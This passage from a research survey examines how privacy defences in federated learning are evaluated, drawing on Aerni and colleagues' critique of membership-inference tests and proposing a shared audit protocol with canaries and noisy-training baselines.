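Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, examined five defences against membership inference that had no formal guarantee. All five concern the finished model rather than the messages clients send, and the tests used only CIFAR-10, but the mistakes the paper found could affect any privacy test.

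An attack's average success rate can hide a serious leak about one person. A defence that revealed whether one particular person was in the training data, and nothing about anyone else, would give that person no privacy. Yet its average leak could be made as small as one likes by adding people to the dataset. Exposure also varies in real data. A study that trained 20,000 models found that an attacker with a 0.1% false-alarm rate could identify the most exposed image as training data 99.9% of the time, compared with 4% across the whole dataset.

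Training 20,000 models for every test is impractical, so the study trained 64 models and planted 500 canaries, records chosen to be as exposed as the most vulnerable natural records. The right canary depends on the defence. Mislabelled images worked for most defences, but SELENA, which trains its final model on the predictions of other models, exposed a mislabelled image far more if the training data also held a near-copy of it. The attack identified 52.7% of canaries with the near-copies and 13.8% without them. A defence that trains on synthetic images looked like one of the most private on average, but the attack identified 72.2% of its canaries.

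Weak attacks have also made defences look stronger than they were. HAMP, which randomises the confidence of a model's predictions, held a standard attack to 2.1%. An attack that ignored confidence and used only the predicted labels did almost three times as well.

The noise baselines were also weak. None of the original papers compared its defence with a noise-trained model above 80% accuracy, although their own models were much more accurate. Aerni and colleagues instead tuned noisy training for accuracy and accepted an $\varepsilon$ in the thousands or higher, which guarantees practically nothing. At 91% accuracy, the resulting model still leaked at least 5.5 times less than the other defences of similar accuracy. Noise can therefore be a strong defence in practice even when its formal guarantee is practically worthless, and designers of obfuscation schemes should compare their schemes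 with noisy training tuned this way. However, noisy training failed to protect the most exposed records when it was tuned to reach around 92% accuracy.

Designers asked for a proof of security can fairly reply that people rely on ciphers such as AES without one, as Aerni and colleagues point out. But experts have publicly tried to break AES for decades, whereas most obfuscation schemes have been tested only by their designers.

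Recent audits have adopted parts of this standard. The *Technical Report for the Forgotten-by-Design Project* (2025) endorses measuring success at low false-alarm rates and focusing on vulnerable records. Touat and colleagues use canaries in decentralised learning, but their near-worst-case attacker judges records by a simple entropy score, and Aerni and colleagues note that calibrating the threshold to each record makes attacks much stronger. *When Topology Betrays Privacy* (2026) is closer to the kind of audit required for random weights because its attackers recover hidden weights, although only weights that are whole multiples of a known unit.

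### The designers' tests by these standards

Most tests of these schemes are too weak to show that the schemes protect data. Wang and Poor didn't adapt their attack to the scheme, nor did Miao and colleagues, and neither Atallah nor Hayati and colleagues tested any attack. Cheng and colleagues ran a stronger test, in which colluding clients used the scheme's own equations. But they solved those equations by least squares, which ignores how clients draw the weights, and an informed attacker would know how the weights are drawn. None of these researchers looked for the most exposed record.

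A test also needs to show that its attack works when there is no defence. Wang and Poor's test does this. Yue and colleagues found that, under Geiping and colleagues' attack, undefended federated averaging looked as private as the best defences because the attack couldn't handle large images and several local epochs.

Attacks may do no better than guessing against a scheme that other attacks can still break. Yang, Feng and colleagues (2020) test such a scheme in *An Accuracy-Lossless Perturbation Method for Defending Privacy Attacks in Federated Learning*. A trusted server multiplies the model's parameters by secret positive numbers before sending them to curious clients, and later removes the effect from their gradients. They report that membership attacks succeeded about 50% of the time and reconstruction about 10% on ten-class data, both no better than guessing. They acknowledge that the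 method doesn't stop every attack by a curious client.

However, the published formula multiplies all the weights of a first-layer unit by the same positive number. For example, a factor of 7 turns the weights (2, −1, 3) into (14, −7, 21). A client can't tell the original size of the weights, but it can see their exact ratios. It also knows which inputs activate the unit, because a positive factor doesn't change that. The client could try to fit a new output layer to these signals using its own data, then attack the repaired model. This attack is inferred from the formula and has not been tested. Attacks that use the scrambled model without repairing it did no better than chance, but that is little evidence of whether this one would fail.

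A search by title found no independent test of Wang and Poor's scheme or of FLUE, but the search wasn't exhaustive, so one may exist. The leakage calculations in the previous section can't replace such a test, because they assume conditions, such as equal unit errors, that a real network may not meet.

### A test both sides could accept

The following proposal combines the critics' standards with conditions that designers could reasonably insist on. It is not a published protocol.

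The test would assume that the attacker knows the code, the distributions of all random values, the starting model and any public weights, but not the values drawn. Clients would draw those with a cryptographic generator. Designers make different claims about different observers, so the test would report separate results for one curious neighbour, for all but one of the neighbours colluding, and for an eavesdropper on every link. The attacker would also get public data similar to the clients' data, but would have to infer the clients' true labels from the messages.

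Critics would write the attacks, and designers could check that the attacks use only what the attacker is agreed to know. The attacks should include subtracting messages to cancel the model, running the likelihood search described above over one round and over many, and training a network to undo simulated obfuscation. Each attack must first succeed against the same training without obfuscation. It should also succeed against a weakened version of the scheme, such as one that reveals the step sizes, to show that it can use such information when it is available.

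**Data and training.** MNIST would allow comparison with the original experiments, and CIFAR-10 with the work of Aerni and colleagues. A text model would test whether zeros in the gradient expose the words a user typed. The tests should also include a problem with few parameters, such as locating a sensor, because random weights may protect data best in such problems. Using batches of 1, 16 and 64, one and five local steps, and rounds both early and near convergence would cover the conditions on which the results of published attacks differ.

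The main results would be the share of canaries that the attacker identifies at a 0.1% false-alarm rate and the best reconstruction of any one record. With 500 canaries and 64 training runs, the attacker makes 32,000 guesses. Half of them concern records that weren't in the training data, so a 0.1% rate corresponds to 16 false alarms, which is enough for a usable estimate. Wang and Poor averaged their results over 1,000 runs, so 64 runs are feasible for networks of the size they used.

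Several baselines would help interpret a failed attack. Attacking the final model alone shows how much would leak even if the clients' messages revealed nothing, and running an image generator without any message shows how much of a reconstruction is guesswork. The main comparison would be with training that uses clipping and added noise, tuned to the same accuracy as the obfuscation scheme and attacked with the same effort. Attacking a scheme whose masks cancel in the sum would show how much the exact total reveals.

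Both sides would have to agree beforehand on what counts as success. A reasonable rule is that an obfuscation scheme passes against a given observer if the messages that observer sees expose the canaries no more than noisy training does at equal accuracy. If the scheme passes against a single neighbour but fails against an eavesdropper, its designers could still claim that it protects against a single neighbour. To help find attacks that nobody thought of in time, they could also publish the recorded messages as an open challenge, like those for InstaHide and NeuraCrypt.
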